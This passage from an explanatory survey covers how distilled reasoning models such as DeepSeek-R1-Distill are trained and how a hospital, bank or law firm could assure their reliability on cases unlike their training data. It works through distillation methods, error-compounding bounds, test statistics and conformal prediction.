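# Assurance of distilled reasoning models beyond their training data in medicine, law and finance

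## Distilled reasoning models and what it means to extrapolate

A distilled reasoning model is a small language model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. The larger model is the teacher, the smaller one is the student, and the student before this training is the base model. Language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers.

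Student models of this kind appeal to hospitals, banks and law firms because they run on hardware that an ordinary organisation can own. But they are hard to vouch for, because the best-known ones were trained mostly on mathematics and programming, and a clinic or a loan office will use them for other tasks. Assurance is about how someone there decides what evidence would justify relying on the models' answers.

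### How a teacher's text becomes a student

The standard example is the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the teacher, R1, with 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and six students with 1.5 billion to 70 billion.

Distillation starts with the teacher writing solutions. DeepSeek gathered questions whose answers it could check and sampled several solutions to each from an intermediate version of R1, saved after the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Anyone who compares a student with the public R1 is therefore comparing it with a model closely related to its teacher, not the teacher itself.

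DeepSeek then kept only the correct solutions. It checked them with fixed rules where possible and otherwise used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the solution with the known answer. It also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation. Some bad reasoning can still get through, because a rule that compares final answers cannot catch a faulty step that leaves the answer unchanged.

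Filtering the teacher's answers may matter less than it sounds. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build such training sets, and none of the many answer filters tested improved the student significantly. QwQ-32B also produced better students than R1 despite scoring lower itself. For assurance, a student's good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that its training text was sound, and a teacher's high score doesn't reliably predict a strong student.

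The last step is fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. For a question $x$ and a teacher's text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and all the teacher's text up to that point. If the teacher wrote "5" and the student gave "5" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds 0.11. DeepSeek ran two or three passes over the data and stopped there, with no reinforcement learning for the students.

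That formula doesn't account for whether the text is true. It gives a token that states a drug dose the same weight as the "hmm" before it, and "hmm" is common in R1's traces. Long samples also count for more than short ones because they have more tokens to predict, so sample counts alone don't show what the students mostly learned from. The first two columns below are DeepSeek's, and the shares are calculated from its sample counts and average lengths.

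| Domain | Samples | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% | 36% |
| General | 177,812 | 22% | 6% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1% | 1% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1% | 1% |

The table has no row for medicine, law or finance. Any training data from these fields falls under the general and science rows, which together make up about 7% of the tokens.

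The benchmark results have a similar tilt. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, the 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of problems on a single attempt, against 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same student scored 49.1% and GPT-4o 49.9%. The smallest student scored about three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but trailed it by 16 points on GPQA. This may be partly because the 1.5B and 7B students started from base models already specialised in mathematics. For a buyer, a high score in one subject was little guide to performance in another, and DeepSeek-AI reported no results for the students in medicine, law or finance.

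Distillation became popular because it worked better than direct reinforcement learning at this size. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The distilled student built on the same base model scored 72.6%.

### When the student writes and the teacher marks

In the formula above, the preceding text $y_{<t}$ always comes from the teacher during training, but in use it comes from the student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, after which the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to go on. The student has had no practice at recovering, so even on an ordinary question a slip can lead it into text less and less like anything it trained on. In the worst case, the harm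 grows faster than the length of the answer.

On-policy distillation is a response to this. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher scores each token by assigning probabilities to what the student wrote or to the alternatives at that point. Training on the teacher's text is called off-policy distillation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) isolates the difference by using the same prompt and the same comparison between teacher and student in both kinds of run, changing only the model that generates the training text. The R1-Distill students were trained entirely off-policy. Off-policy distillation needs only the teacher's written output, which is one reason so many people can do it.

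Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpolated Policy Distillation* that teacher-written traces contain better reasoning but are hard for a weak student to learn from, while student-written traces suit the student but are full of mistakes. In one of their comparisons, a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained on the text of a 4-billion-parameter teacher improved from 12.5% to 34.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its scores fell on two sets of competition problems, from 7.2% to 5.3% and from 7.9% to 4.7%. Those falls are small and start from a low base, so they are weak evidence that the training hurt performance on hard problems, but the gain on easy problems plainly did not carry over. Their method draws each token from a blend of the two models, with a weight of one tenth on the teacher in the standard setting. It did better than training on either model's traces alone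 on the reasoning benchmarks they used.

Song and Zheng point out that a capable teacher can also give bad guidance once the student has gone wrong. On-policy training therefore depends on how well the teacher can correct bad solutions, which is a different skill from writing good ones.

### Which distilled models people use in late 2026

Nobody keeps a register of where distilled reasoning models are used, and the usual substitute, download counts, is a poor one. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that public usage data doesn't capture private, local use of small models. A hospital would be using them in this way.

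The R1-Distill family is old but still widely downloaded. DEV.co, which relists figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, showed about 881,000 downloads of the 32-billion-parameter student over 30 days in mid-2026 and listed the model's last update as February 2025. NVIDIA distributes the same model with a note that it is "ready for commercial use".

Developers now use distillation to train many newer model families. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article published in July, reports that Google distilled Gemma 3 from a large teacher during post-training, and infers from a similar description that Gemma 4 was distilled the same way. Alibaba distilled its small Qwen3 models on-policy from a large teacher, using roughly a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning would have taken. In August 2026, Hugging Face's download counter for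 the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 stood at 9.88 million. The article also covers DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but "distilled" means something different for these large models, because their teachers are mostly specialised versions of the student at the same size.

Small Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models also let users turn written thinking on or off. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) tested four of them in both modes, and had to cap the Qwen models' thinking at 8,192 tokens because the traces otherwise ran too long. A hospital that tests a model with one mode or cap and runs it with another has tested a different system from the one it uses.

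Volunteers also make student models. One example, hosted by the company FriendliAI, is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its model card reports 94.5% on GSM8K, slightly above the figure given for its teacher, and its other results cover mathematics, physics and chemistry. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, put the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448, with around 200 new ones a day. Many of these are compressed copies rather than distillations, but an organisation looking for a small reasoning model will still find thousands, and the documentation may consist of only a few mathematics scores.

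### Why hospitals, banks and law firms want small ones

Privacy is the first consideration. Organisations have a duty to keep patient notes, client files and account records confidential, and staff can use a model on the organisation's own machines without sending any of these records to an outside company.

The cost of running a model depends mostly on how much memory it needs. A 32-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes about 65 gigabytes. Quantization to 4 bits per parameter cuts that by roughly 75%, according to KDnuggets, to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card. R1 itself would need over 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits. KDnuggets cites community testing in which one common 4-bit format keeps 90–95% of the original's output quality. That figure is imprecise and isn't based on medical or legal tasks, and quantization is another way the model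 used in a clinic may differ from the one that was tested. *Thinking with DistilQwen* presents four series of distilled models designed to balance accuracy and speed for industry use.

The remaining attraction of open models is control. An organisation can tune an open model on local data and domestic hardware, under its own country's law. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) connects this benefit with national independence in AI. The organisation can also keep the version fixed, whereas a hosted service may change overnight.

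An organisation that runs a model locally also takes on responsibility for its safety. DeepSeek-AI tested R1 against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training, and found that 4.3% of responses were unsafe with the company's external filter and 85.9% without it. These figures are for the teacher model and concern malicious users, not difficult patients, but they show how much of a hosted product's safety can depend on components that aren't included when the model is downloaded.

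### What counts as extrapolation

Informally, a model interpolates when a new case falls within the range of its training data and extrapolates when the case falls outside it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes this distinction in terms of the "envelope" of the training data and reports the common belief that neural networks are good at interpolating and bad at extrapolating.

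Whether an input falls inside the training envelope can depend on how the input is represented. Freeborn repeats an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby and failed on odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network was interpolating. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so a network that takes in binary digits had no training examples with a 1 in that place, and 7 is outside the envelope.

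*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that the most natural exact definition of interpolation is too strict. Under this definition, a case counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region that contains all the points and every straight line between them. The paper argues that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. A rough calculation with 1,000 patients and 1,000 independent measurements of each shows why. A new patient has a 2 in 1,001 chance of having the highest or lowest value so far on any given measurement, so the chance of staying within the observed range on all of them is about 13.5%. The chance of falling in the convex hull is lower still, because the hull covers only part of the region within those ranges. Almost every patient is an outlier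 in some respect, so under this definition a model that works at all is extrapolating.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* by examining the networks' last hidden layer, the internal representation just before the output. Most test cases fell inside the hull there, but several measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than whether a case was inside the hull. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since natural data tend to lie on a much thinner surface within the high-dimensional space, and a case can be on that surface while outside the hull.

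Practical assurance does not require settling the geometry. A hospital cannot compute the hull of a training set it has never seen, but it can ask whether its cases differ from the training cases in kind, length, form or facts. Here, extrapolation means handling cases that differ in any of these ways. A model can fail on one of these differences and not another, so each needs its own test.

| Form | Example |
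| --- | --- |
| New combination of tasks | The training data cover kidney dosing and drug interactions apart; a patient with failing kidneys who takes warfarin needs both in one judgement. |
| Longer reasoning | A bank traces the owner of a borrower through twelve holding companies, where training examples stopped at three. |
| Changed format | A diagnosis familiar from multiple-choice examinations arrives as an abbreviated ward note with no options. |
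| Newer facts or rules | An appeal court overturned the leading precedent after the training data ended. |
| Another jurisdiction or patient group | A contract falls under Scots law, which does not require each side to give something in exchange, and the training examples assumed English law, which generally does. |
| Missing information | A lender asks whether a borrower has stayed under a debt limit, and the file omits the current debt. |

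Some of these are certain to arise, because a student whose weights date from February 2025 cannot contain a rule made in 2026. A lawyer can paste the new judgment and the Scots rule into the prompt, but that only helps if the model uses them. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) cite tests in which accuracy fell consistently when researchers changed the conditions of familiar tasks, for example by setting arithmetic in base 9. They conclude that language models extrapolate from patterns in their training data and that the prompt determines which patterns they use. Their broader claim, that such models never really apply knowledge to new problems, relies on experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 and is harder to accept now. The narrower finding is more worrying for a small student, because working on a contract under an unfamiliar law is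 a familiar task with one condition changed.

Missing information differs from the other cases because the best response is to ask for the figure or decline to answer. R1's data is very unlikely to have taught either response. A filter that keeps only solutions matching a known answer leaves little room for examples of good refusals. The data also offered little practice at asking the user questions, because samples averaged 1.0 rounds of conversation. DeepSeek-AI warned that this might limit R1 in longer exchanges.

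A student model has two sets of training data: the distillation set, which is sometimes documented, and the far larger body of text used to train the base model, which usually is not. A question about Scots contracts may be covered in the base model's text but not in the distillation set, in which case the student has been trained on the facts but not on extended reasoning about them. Even developers find it difficult to establish what a model's training data contains. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-token sequences with its benchmarks, but acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases.

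### The same student in two places

Suppose that a student is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. The numbers are invented and the arithmetic is general. If a share $u$ of the cases is unfamiliar, overall accuracy is

$$0.9\,(1-u) + 0.6\,u = 0.9 - 0.3\,u.$$

The same student model is 88.5% accurate on a test set where 5% of cases are unfamiliar and 81% accurate in a clinic where 30% are. Its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same, so the drop comes entirely from the change in mix. This is a simple instance of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on.

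The error rate is 7.5 percentage points higher in the clinic than in the test, which means 190 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 115. Unfamiliar cases account for 20 of the 115 errors in the test, few enough that a reviewer could attribute them to chance. In the clinic, they account for 120 of the 190.

The mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases can also reverse a choice between products. A rival student that is right on 88% of both kinds would score half a point lower than the first student on the test but seven points higher in the clinic. A buyer who saw only the two overall test scores would pick the wrong one. Separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar cases would prevent that mistake, provided the test has enough unfamiliar cases to measure (5% of 1,000 is only 50) and somebody can estimate the clinic's mix. The 60% is an average over the forms in the table, so the student may do worse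 at a hospital with many incomplete records than at one with many rare diseases.

A student could do less harm with the same knowledge if it flagged its unreliable answers. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If this student gave every answer 90% confidence, it would be well calibrated on familiar cases and overconfident by 30 percentage points on the rest. Abstention means declining to answer because the question has no answer as posed or lies beyond the model's competence. If the student abstained on exactly the unfamiliar cases, it would answer 70% of the clinic's questions with 90% accuracy and pass the others to a doctor.

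Whoever approves the system then has to justify that decision. An assurance case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use has to cover the mix of cases as well as the task. Otherwise, people will rely on the 88.5% from the test when the figure for the clinic is 81%.

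## What theory and statistics can guarantee

The calculation that a student model's accuracy would fall from 88.5% on the test to 81% in the clinic used its accuracy on unfamiliar cases, which a real buyer doesn't know. Learning theory and statistics offer several ways to bound that accuracy, but all of them rest on assumptions, and distilled language models violate some of the important ones.

### From old cases to new ones

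Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers, a population $S$ of old cases and a population $T$ of new ones. Leaving aside an allowance for sampling error, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on old and new cases. Any two classifiers of the same type as $h$ disagree on some fraction of old cases and some fraction of new cases. The distance $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any such pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of the error rates on old and new cases that any single classifier of that type can reach.

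If a lender's model is wrong on 10% of last year's applications, half the distance between those applications and this year's is 0.08, and $\lambda$ is 0.04, then its error rate this year is at most 22%. The theorem holds for any classifier of the given type, however it was trained, so the lender can use its own past test set as the old cases instead of the training data.

The lender can also estimate the distance without knowing any right answers. It trains a second classifier to tell old applications from new ones. If the classifier can do this easily, the distance is large.

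$\lambda$ can't be estimated from unlabelled data. For example, two sets of contracts could be word for word the same, with one set under English law and the other under Scots law, and the right answer could differ for 20% of them. The texts are identical, so the distance is zero. But a classifier that reads only the text must get each of those contracts wrong under one law or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.20. A model with a 10% error rate under English law could have any error rate from 10% to 30% under Scots law, and the unlabelled contracts don't show which. Finding out requires the right answers for a sample of Scots contracts, and anyone who has those can measure the model's error directly without the theorem.

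Ben-David and colleagues mostly have in mind problems where $\lambda$ is small, such as moving a spam filter from one person's email to another's, since people broadly agree on what spam is. A new jurisdiction or a revised clinical guideline can change the correct answer to the same question, so $\lambda$ may be large.

The allowance for sampling error causes trouble too. It is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

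where $m$ is the number of unlabelled cases from each population, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $D$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers this type of classifier can fit. With $D = 1{,}000$ and a million cases from each side, the allowance alone is about 0.68. A network with billions of parameters can fit far more patterns than that, so the limit on its error rate comes out above 100%. For a language model, the formula is useful for showing which information is missing, not for calculating anything.

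Missing facts set a minimum error rate. Take the lender's file that omits the borrower's current debt, and suppose that 70% of borrowers with otherwise identical files are within their limit. The best possible guess is wrong 30% of the time, however long the model reasons. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, prove a general version of this. They state their theorems for students trained on answers alone, but this step of the proof requires only that the model cannot see the missing fact.

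### When one slip leads to another

Ben-David's classifier answers once and stops. A reasoning model keeps reading its own output, so an early mistake changes the input for everything that follows. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert, for example at steering a car in a racing game. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

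$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, at no more than 1 per step, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\pi$ the learner. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ is the learner's chance of departing from the expert's choice in situations that the expert gets into. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, the learner can make up to 4 more mistakes than the expert.

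If the learner instead keeps its error rate to 1% in the situations it gets into itself, it makes at most $uT\varepsilon$ extra mistakes, where $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, that is 0.2 mistakes. This is the theoretical case for on-policy distillation, although the comparison slightly favours it, because a student may well find it harder to reach a 1% error rate on its own flawed text than on the teacher's clean text.

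The square appears because there are $T$ chances to slip and each slip can spoil up to $T$ steps. The bound is loose, though. If the first slip makes every later step wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{20}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 1.97,$$

about half the limit but still ten times 0.2. With longer traces the limit soon stops being informative. At a 1% error rate it permits 100 mistakes in 100 steps, and reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens.

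How fast errors grow with the number of steps $T$ also depends on what counts as a mistake. Someone who looks only at the final answer cares whether there was any slip, and with a 1% chance of a slip at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one is at most 20%. This bound grows with $T$, not $T^2$, even for a student that never recovers. The $T^2$ growth matters to people who rely on the reasoning itself, such as a doctor who reads the steps before deciding whether to trust the conclusion.

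Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that even the remaining growth with length is avoidable in principle. They study logarithmic loss, which is the loss that DeepSeek used for its students. Suppose that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that the set $\Pi$ of models the learner could become includes a perfect copy of the expert. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

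$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R$ is the range of the total score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the logarithm is 50 and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 4 percentage points, and it makes no difference whether the traces have 20 steps or 2,000.

The proof compares whole sequences instead of single steps. The chance that the learner and expert disagree at some point in a sequence is the same whichever of them generates it, so there is no added error when the learner takes over. The result also depends on the learner using the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

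Distillation does not meet the condition that some setting of the student's parameters copies the teacher perfectly. There is little reason to think that 7 billion parameters can reproduce a teacher with 671 billion. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. In bad cases, next-token training produces a student that is further from the teacher than the best possible student, by a factor proportional to the length of the text. Over 1,000 tokens, a best achievable distance of 0.0001 could become a distance on the order of 0.1. The paper proves that every training objective that sums token-by-token losses has this weakness in the worst case, even if it uses the student's own text, so on-policy distillation does not solve the problem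 of a student that is too small.

Feedback on the learner's own writing may help with a different problem, a teacher that makes mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that the teacher acts at random with probability $\eta$ at each step, and that the learner must match the teacher without those errors. If the learner sees only recorded traces, the number it needs grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With 1% noise, that factor is 1.25 for 20 steps and roughly 24,000 for 1,000. If the learner writes and the noisy teacher comments at every step, the requirement grows only with about the square of the number of steps.

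That analysis assumes the learner trains on every trace. DeepSeek threw away the traces with wrong answers, which must have removed some of the noise, so the exponential figure probably overstates the problem for its student models.

### Backtracking, and what on-policy training adds

Driving demonstrations rarely show the driver going off the road and coming back, but reasoning traces often show recovery, because teachers such as R1 often notice a mistake and redo the step. A student can learn to do the same. Suppose that after a slip, each new step has a one-in-four chance of correcting the student's course. A slip then leads to four wrong steps on average, and a 20-step trace with a 1% slip rate has at most 0.8 wrong steps in expectation, compared with 1.97 if the student never recovers. Ross and colleagues account for recovery with $u$, which stays small if the expert can recover from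 the learner's mistake within a few steps.

Backtracking weakens the argument that errors compound, but only for errors the student model can detect. The training traces show the teacher model correcting its own mistakes, and the student will make other mistakes.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, looked for signs of compounding errors in a 4-billion-parameter student that had already gone through off-policy distillation. They compared the student's next-token predictions after its own text with its predictions after the teacher's text, and the two diverged more as the traces got longer. The teacher also gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did, so its feedback mostly penalized those tokens without indicating better ones. These results support the mechanism, but they don't show how much harm it does because they measure differences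 in probabilities rather than wrong answers.

One remedy is to train the student on examples of recovering from its own mistakes. The student writes until the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step. The method then finds the step where the teacher's score dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a correction starting just before it. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it. This improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average, which suggests that practice at recovery helps but that students have other weaknesses too.

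Direct comparisons of on-policy and off-policy distillation have favored on-policy training less than the theory does. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, tuned each method separately on four small models whose teachers started from the same base model as the student. The two methods reached nearly identical accuracy, but on-policy training used 15 to 23 times as much computing time. They also revisited four published comparisons in which on-policy training had won. Most of its advantage disappeared when the off-policy students had well-chosen settings and trained only on successful traces, which is roughly what one would expect if noise in the teacher's text was part of the problem.

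With larger teachers, which is closer to the R1-Distill case, Xie and colleagues found that off-policy students kept more of the teacher's gains in the training domains but lost more performance outside them. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports a similar pattern. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, its best off-policy students averaged 73% and its best on-policy students 72%, but the on-policy students did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle. Ordinary test scores may therefore not reflect the benefit of on-policy training that matters most for extrapolation.

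In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), students trained on a fixed set of text that they had written at the start could end up more accurate than students that kept generating new text. This suggests that training on student-like text matters more than keeping that text up to date. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that a misleading teacher can suppress a student's correct responses under the usual on-policy objective. For example, a student whose base model answered some Scots law questions correctly could lose that ability if its teacher confidently applied English law.

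### Problems longer than the training examples

So far $T$ has been the same in training and in use. The problem is harder when $T$ is larger in use. For example, a bank may need to trace a borrower through twelve holding companies with a student trained on chains of three. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, tested whether written reasoning helps models handle longer problems than those in their training data. They built a set of 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false, and fine-tuned existing open models on proofs up to the median length. They trained one version of each model to write out the proof before answering and the other to answer immediately. They then tested both versions on statements that needed longer proofs.

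Written reasoning helped on broad and shallow families of problems, which had many different statements that each took relatively few steps, but hurt on narrow and deep ones. It hurt most on puzzles based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole has at least two pigeons), where proofs can become very long. On these puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned in writing scored up to 50 percentage points below the one that answered directly.

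A search program, not a teacher model, generated these proofs, and they included the program's dead ends and backtracking. Clean examples of backtracking were therefore not enough to make the models reliable on longer problems. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer outright errors, but they often failed to finish on deep problems. An organisation would notice an unfinished proof, provided it doesn't treat a trace cut off at the token limit as an answer. Some failures were harder to see, because a correct verdict did not always come with a valid proof.

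To understand the reversal, Tong and colleagues studied a simpler task with $B$ separate chains of $D$ items, in which each item leads to the next. The model must decide whether one given item eventually leads to another. A model that writes out its reasoning may have to follow up to $D$ links, so $D$ is the depth. A larger $B$ makes the task broader because it allows more possible questions. The same pattern appeared in this task, and they could derive how breadth, depth and network size affect the result. They don't claim that the derivation explains the large models.

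Tracing ownership through holding companies is almost exactly this chain task, so a bank has reason to worry about depth. Diagnosis may often be broader and shallower, with widely varied patients and fewer dependent steps for each. The comparison with diagnosis is an analogy, because nobody can count distinct clinical problems the way one counts logical statements.

### What a clean test record is worth

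A buyer can also set theories of learning aside and test the finished model. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the buyer tries $n$ independent cases, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the buyer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To get below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases, each with an answer that an expert has checked. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

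The rule needs no assumptions about how the model works, which makes it attractive for distilled models, but it does need test cases drawn in the same way as the cases in use. If a student passes every case in the test set of 1,000, of which 5% are unfamiliar, the limit on its overall failure rate is 0.3%. For unfamiliar cases the limit is about 6%, because the test included only 50 of them. In a clinic where 30% of cases are unfamiliar, the student could therefore fail on unfamiliar cases alone in 1.8% of all cases, six times the overall limit from the test.

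Test cases can also easily fail to be independent. If a tester turns 30 questions into 300 by changing names and doses, the test has closer to 30 independent cases, and the limit is nearer 10% than 1%.

Reasoning models also choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can pass a question in one run and fail it in the next. A number called the seed fixes those random choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each. All nine were distilled models or descendants of them, including the 1.5B and 7B R1 students. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, changing only the seed moved scores by up to 15 percentage points. Several developers had trained the 1.5B student further and reported improvements, but these fell within the range of the original student's variation across seeds.

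Much of this variation would be expected by chance. A model that is right 30% of the time can have a standard deviation between runs of up to $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/30}$, or about 8 points, on 30 questions. With 1,000 questions, the limit would be about 1.4 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on test sets as small as AIME, which has 30 questions. DeepSeek averaged 64, so the 7B student's 55.5% on AIME does not depend on a single lucky run. But averaging reduces only the random variation in the model's answers. It does not reduce the variation that comes from which questions were chosen, so ten runs of 30 questions cannot be counted as 300 cases when applying the rule of three.

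The 7B student's AIME score also varied by up to 6 points depending on which of five computing clusters ran it. A hospital should therefore run its acceptance test on the hardware it will use, and have the model answer each case as many times as it will in practice, which is usually once.

### Answer sets with guaranteed coverage

A doctor can't tell from a low average failure rate which answers to doubt. For each case, conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and it guarantees how often these sets contain the right answer.

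The method starts with a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each case, it computes a score that is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability. To miss the right answer at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as a threshold $q$. For a new case, the method returns the set of answers whose scores are no higher than $q$.

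With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a breathless patient, if the model gives probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 25% for a clot in the lung, 12% for heart failure and 8% for bronchitis, the doctor sees only pneumonia and the clot.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient is just like the other 99, the score of the new patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and at 90 of those ranks it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds for a poor model too, although its sets will be long and unhelpful.

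"Just like" has an exact meaning here. The calibration cases and the new one must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, and a change in the mix of cases breaks it. Suppose that the sets contain the right answer for 92% of familiar cases and 52% of unfamiliar ones. With 5% unfamiliar cases in the calibration set, coverage is 90%, as promised. In the clinic with 30% it is

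$$0.7 \times 0.92 + 0.3 \times 0.52 = 0.80.$$

Even before the shift, the 90% was only an average, and doctors with unfamiliar cases were getting 52%.

Reweighting can restore average coverage in the clinic to at least 90%. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how common its type is in the clinic divided by how common it is in the calibration set. Unfamiliar cases get a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6 and familiar ones 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. The threshold becomes the lowest score at which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight, a total that includes the new case's own weight. Reweighting reduces precision because a few cases now carry much of the weight, so 1,000 calibration cases give about as much precision as 430 equally weighted ones.

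In practice the hospital has to estimate the weights, which it can do from unlabelled records with the same kind of classifier that measures the distance in Ben-David's bound. Reweighting shares the bound's limitation, because it assumes that the right answer to a given input has not changed and that every type of case in the clinic also appears in the calibration set. Reweighting English contracts cannot show what Scots law requires, and a hospital cannot reweight cases of a disease that is missing from its calibration set.

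Free text causes a separate difficulty because a treatment plan or legal opinion doesn't come with a short list of answers to score, as a multiple-choice question does. Developers can have the model write several candidate answers and choose among those, but no threshold can include the right answer if the model never wrote it. A small student model is especially likely to miss the right answer on an unfamiliar case, and the hospital can find out how often this happens only by having experts mark some of those cases.

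## Training experiments on what students learn from a teacher's reasoning

To test how a student model does on unfamiliar cases, researchers need to know which cases are unfamiliar to it, and for most models this isn't known. Some researchers write the training data themselves so that they know exactly what a model was trained on. Others train copies of one model on different reasoning traces and compare the results. Nearly all of this work uses mathematics, code or puzzles, because a program can check the answers.

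### A language with two operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language of letter strings. One operation, F1, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, F2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. In each problem, the model is given a string and two operations to apply, and it writes the intermediate string, the remaining operation, and the answer. For APPL with F1 and then F2, it should write NCCY, F2, CCYN.

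The models got every trace and answer right on pairs of operations from the training data, but almost none right on new pairs, even when the training data included both operations in other pairs.

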